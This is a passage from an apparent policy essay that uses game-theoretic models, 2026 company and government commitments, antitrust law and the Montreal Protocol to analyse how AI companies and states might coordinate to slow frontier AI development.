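The two governments that signed the ABM Treaty controlled the missile defences they gave up, but private companies own most of the AI systems that a safety regime would limit. A deal that suits governments can hurt these companies. If the United States loosened export controls in exchange for China's restraint, it would gain a safety agreement and Nvidia would gain customers, but American developers would face stronger Chinese competitors. A deal can also be acceptable to companies but hurt their government. A rule that slowed every American developer equally would not change any developer's chance of beating the others, but it would let China catch up with all of them.

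Governments have more power over companies than over each other. If a regime costs a company 10 but is worth 100 to its country, the legislature can impose the regime or compensate the company out of the gain. A company's consent is therefore less essential than a superpower's, but it still matters because companies lobby and can move. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so strict national rules might just lead countries to compete for them.

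### Why one careful company achieves little

Askell and colleagues gave an early account of this collective action problem among AI companies. The companies are more likely to cooperate if five things are true:

- They trust one another.
- They gain a lot when everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by exploiting the others' restraint.
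- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

In the first section's example of two equal rivals, cooperation was worth only 4.6 to each. A company that held back alone lost 31.7, and one that exploited its rival's restraint gained 26.6.

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers make them pay for their failures. These pressures are weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe and no company could pay the damages from a large enough disaster. But Askell and colleagues concede that coming first may not be worth much, since latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. If so, a company would lose less by holding back than its executives fear.

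Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies join the race, each spends a larger share on speed. With enough companies, they keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. For example, suppose a safe AGI would be worth 100 to the winner, a disaster would be worth −150 to every company, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Winning is worth −25 on average, so a company would prefer that nobody build AGI. But losing to a rival is worth −75, so a company that expects someone to build AGI would rather build it first.

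The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which a company can improve the outcome by committing itself to slower and safer work. If its rivals believe the commitment, they should slow down as well, and every company may end up better off. The model also complicates proposals to limit computing power. When there are few competitors, giving each more resources can make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra on safety.

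Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about a lone commitment. Each company in Gan's model chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay would reduce the total hazard, if every company matched it, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3%. If the three decided together, it would be just r, or 0.25%. The threshold is higher for a lone company because its own delay removes only a third of the danger that a joint delay would, and because it loses ground to its rivals.

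The next table shows what different kinds of restraint achieve in Gan's main scenario.

| Who holds back | Share of computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One company | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All three, with no more than 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| All three, for as long as suits them jointly | 0.06% | 6% |

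The rivals do slow down, but the lone company achieves only 27% of what the same rule would if it bound all three. For a smaller cut, Gan finds that with N companies, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving company would have anyway, and speed up if it is less. With two companies that figure is 0, so the rival always slows down. With five it is 15, so a small cut could easily make the others race harder.

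The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and is far above most estimates in the surveys. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule reduces the danger to 3.8%, so the companies still gain from acting together. The model leaves out the money companies earn from customers along the way. Including it could make a long delay look better or worse.

### Which companies the rules should bind

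A few companies build general-purpose models, and many more adapt them for hospitals, banks or schools. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating only these uses can make the final product less safe.

In their simplest model, a general developer first brings a product to some level of safety, and a specialist can then raise it further. Each company's cost is a constant times the square of the improvement it makes. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The next table assumes a constant of 1, revenue of 2 per unit of safety, and an equal split. In the full model, the companies bargain over the split.

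| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Finished product | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 for the developer, 2 for the specialist | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Without rules, each company stops its safety work early because it pays the full cost but gets only half of the revenue. When a weak rule applies only to the specialist, the developer can skip safety work and leave the specialist to meet the standard. The product becomes less safe, and the specialist loses most of its profit. Stronger rules on both companies make each do the safety work the other would have wanted, so both earn more.

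Both gain only if customers pay for safety, which they may not do when the danger is to other people. The more useful point is the warning that a weak law, one that regulated only the uses of AI, might lead the largest developers to do less safety work than they do now.

### What companies and governments gave up in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. They were asking for restraint but couldn't commit their employers to it.

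In September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy, but it gives up capability only if their findings lead to a delay.

The White House accord of 29 September calls for companies to have internal controls, a team that checks them, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

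Gan points out that the accord also has no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before by going faster. In the model, even if the accord led all three companies to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, they would respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. The model doesn't measure how well audits work, so the accord may still prevent accidents of the kind that happened in July.

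On 30 November, Anthropic made a larger sacrifice by postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay, and called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). In Gan's model, a six-week delay would lower a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31% if it had started level with two rivals.

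Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Anthropic's other steps. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, the waits would add up to 84 days at most. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the danger. Both delays would be shorter in practice, because the company could continue its research with older models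 during the waits.

Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, which makes them a weak test of the Chicago model. A rival has little reason to slow down for a delay that Anthropic could end in January. Gangwar notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) that the company wants others to do the same.

Under the legislation Amodei outlined, frontier companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release, and no company could train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If Congress passed it, the law would restrict capability far more than anything companies have accepted so far.

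Governments have given up less. Besides their channel for AI incidents, the United States and China agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Their AI talks were due in November, and officials discussed making AI cooperation one of the results of Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen that month (The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026)). As of 17 November, public statements still didn't reveal who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

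The summit took place, and NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) treats AI safety as one of its main US-China subjects, along with trade. Neither government has accepted a limit on what it may build, unless the two went much further than their public plans. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would at least move the talks from reporting accidents to preventing them.

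Britain hopes to involve more countries. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Like the accord, the compact could improve how governments and companies handle danger without slowing anyone down.

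| Commitment or proposal | Main cost | Gives up capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None to the companies | No |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Secrecy | No |
| White House accord | Staff time and audit fees | No |
| US-China incident channel | Possible embarrassment | No |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Revenue | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Up to two weeks of faster research per model | Yes, a little |
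| Anthropic's delay in training and transfer of staff | At least six weeks, and some capability research | Yes |
| Amodei's proposed law | Months per model, possibly more | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| Manchester Compact | Disclosure and checks | Not as proposed |

### Whether pacing protects the companies already ahead

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually to keep out competitors.

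The charge has some support. Pacing that slows everyone equally keeps the leaders ahead. An audit that cost $20 million would hardly trouble Anthropic, whose stock market debut in November raised $81 billion, but it could put a start-up out of business. Leading companies can even cite the safety models as a respectable reason for wanting fewer competitors. In Gan's main scenario, a race between two companies has a 53% chance of catastrophe, while one between four or five has an 81% chance. And on the day Anthropic announced its delay, its shares rose by 15.9%. The rise may have had another cause, but investors evidently didn't think the company had done itself serious harm.

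One reply is that the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The rule on waiting would also restrict the leader most, because a company that is behind has fewer new models that the rule would stop it from using. Amodei also wants US states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm in any way (Mowshowitz quotes both passages with approval). A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask instead for a single weak federal law and immunity for anyone who obeyed it.

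Bueno de Mesquita replies more generally that a company may support common rules because they free it from having to sacrifice safety to keep up with its rivals. That motive is selfish, but the rules can still be good for everyone. Sacks's charge is therefore a reason to look closely at where the thresholds are and who sets them, but it doesn't show that pacing is a bad idea.

#### The antitrust obstacle

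Competition law could prevent the leading AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they all wanted to. The United States and Europe forbid many agreements between competitors, including some that restrict technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. A pact between AI companies to delay better products would have a much better purpose, but a court might treat it as a similar restriction. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are legally difficult and need government support.

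Gan distinguishes standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. The US Department of Justice judges qualifying joint standards work under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. But this doesn't guarantee that a pact would survive. A law firm that Gan cites says even the White House accord, which asks companies to meet regularly and set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns.

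A statute avoids most of the antitrust risk of a pact between companies. Companies are allowed to lobby for a law together, and once it passes, each can obey it without making any agreement with its competitors. A statute is also a more believable commitment than a pact, because a company that changes its mind has to get the law changed. A narrow antitrust exemption would be quicker to write, but companies could still abandon the pact whenever it stopped suiting them.

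### Why many states would rather stay outside

Even if the United States, China and their companies all accepted a regime, other countries might prefer to enjoy the extra safety without sharing the cost. The economist Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that, because of this incentive, a treaty nobody can enforce tends to attract few members when full cooperation would bring large gains, and usually attracts many only when there is little to gain.

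A simplified version of Barrett's argument has 20 identical states. A state that holds back gives up 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 4. If all 20 hold back, each gains 20 × 4 − 10 = 70. But no state would do it alone, and two together would each lose 2. Three would each gain 2. If one of the three left, the other two would stop as well, so all three stay. A fourth state has no reason to join, because it already gets 12 without holding back and would get only 6 as a member.

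| Benefit to each state when one holds back | Gain to each if all 20 do | Members in a stable agreement | Each member gains | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 17 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

In the second row, the benefit is so small that 17 states must act before restraint is worthwhile for any of them. Each member's participation is then essential, but the treaty achieves almost nothing.

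The result is less discouraging for AI than it looks, because states are far from identical. If the United States and China account for most of the danger, a treaty between them could secure most of the gain, and each would know that its own refusal would end the deal. But cheaper chips and better algorithms will increase the number of countries that can build dangerous systems. Outsiders could enjoy the safety and also invite the companies that the regime had slowed down, and take those companies' customers.

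#### Minimum participation and trade

The first section described a clause under which the rules bind nobody until enough parties have joined. If the treaty in the example required all 20 states, each would choose between gaining 70 and gaining nothing, so it would sign. But the threat to abandon the treaty isn't believable. If one state refused, the other 19 would still gain 66 each by going ahead, so they probably would. The clause is more convincing between two superpowers, since either might race if the other refused.

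Trade measures make staying outside worse. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each lost trading partner lowers a state's payoff by 0.5. A state that refuses to join the other 19 saves 6, the cost of restraint minus its own share of the benefit, but loses 9.5 in trade, so it does better to join. When membership is low, though, joining makes a state worse off, because it loses more partners than it gains. In this example, a state is better off joining only once 16 others have joined. A minimum of 16 members would therefore let states sign without the risk of ending up in a small group, and once the treaty took effect, the last four would want to join too.

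### What the Montreal Protocol achieved

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used both methods. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption, and it did so at the start of 1989. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later many products that contained them. This removed much of the reason to stay out, since a country that kept making CFCs would lose its best export markets.

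The protocol also made allowances for latecomers. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay for those countries' switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol, and production of the main ozone-destroying gases has almost ended.

Trade measures do not deserve all the credit for the Montreal Protocol's success. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites a US government estimate that the limits would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone. The United States, the treaty's most powerful member, therefore had as little reason to cheat as it did with biological weapons. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes.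 The ozone layer is recovering, even though DuPont's role looks a lot like regulatory capture.

Frontier AI has no harmless substitute that does the same job at a slightly higher price. But its supply chain is concentrated, so the members of a regime could deny outsiders advanced chips, access to data centres and customers. Such a ban would hurt the members' chipmakers, whose lobbying might make the threat hard to keep up. It would also work poorly on China, which makes its own chips. The ban seems better suited to bringing in smaller states after the two largest have agreed.

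#### Open-weight models and latecomers

Developers of open-weight models publish the finished model for anyone to download. No government can reliably block downloads the way customs officers can block physical goods, and the developer can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a danger. A regime would have to test these models before release, and probably apply stricter standards than it does to models a company can switch off.

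Open-weight developers could also undo a slowdown that exempted them. Their best models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the closed developers slowed to half speed and the open ones didn't, the gap would disappear in eight months. Closing the gap might take longer, because some open models improve by learning from the outputs of closed ones. A rule that applies only "at or near the frontier" would have to extend to new companies just as they caught up, when they had the most to lose by accepting it.

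Openness can reduce rivalry as well. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would choose the same slow pace that a common rule would set. Real open-weight developers instead release models after a delay, keep much of their research private, and give foreign rivals and criminals the same access as everyone else. Gan's result therefore supports sharing research among members of a regime, with some control over who else receives it, more than it supports exempting open models.

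A limit on frontier capability would forbid nothing that most countries can do today. Brazil, for example, could accept one now and give up little, especially if membership came with access to the members' models. A country with a developer six months from the limit would ask for much more. The Montreal Protocol gave latecomers ten extra years to adapt, but the same concession in AI would let them overtake the members. A regime would have to offer latecomers money or access instead, and it could offer less to those that joined before they were close to the frontier.
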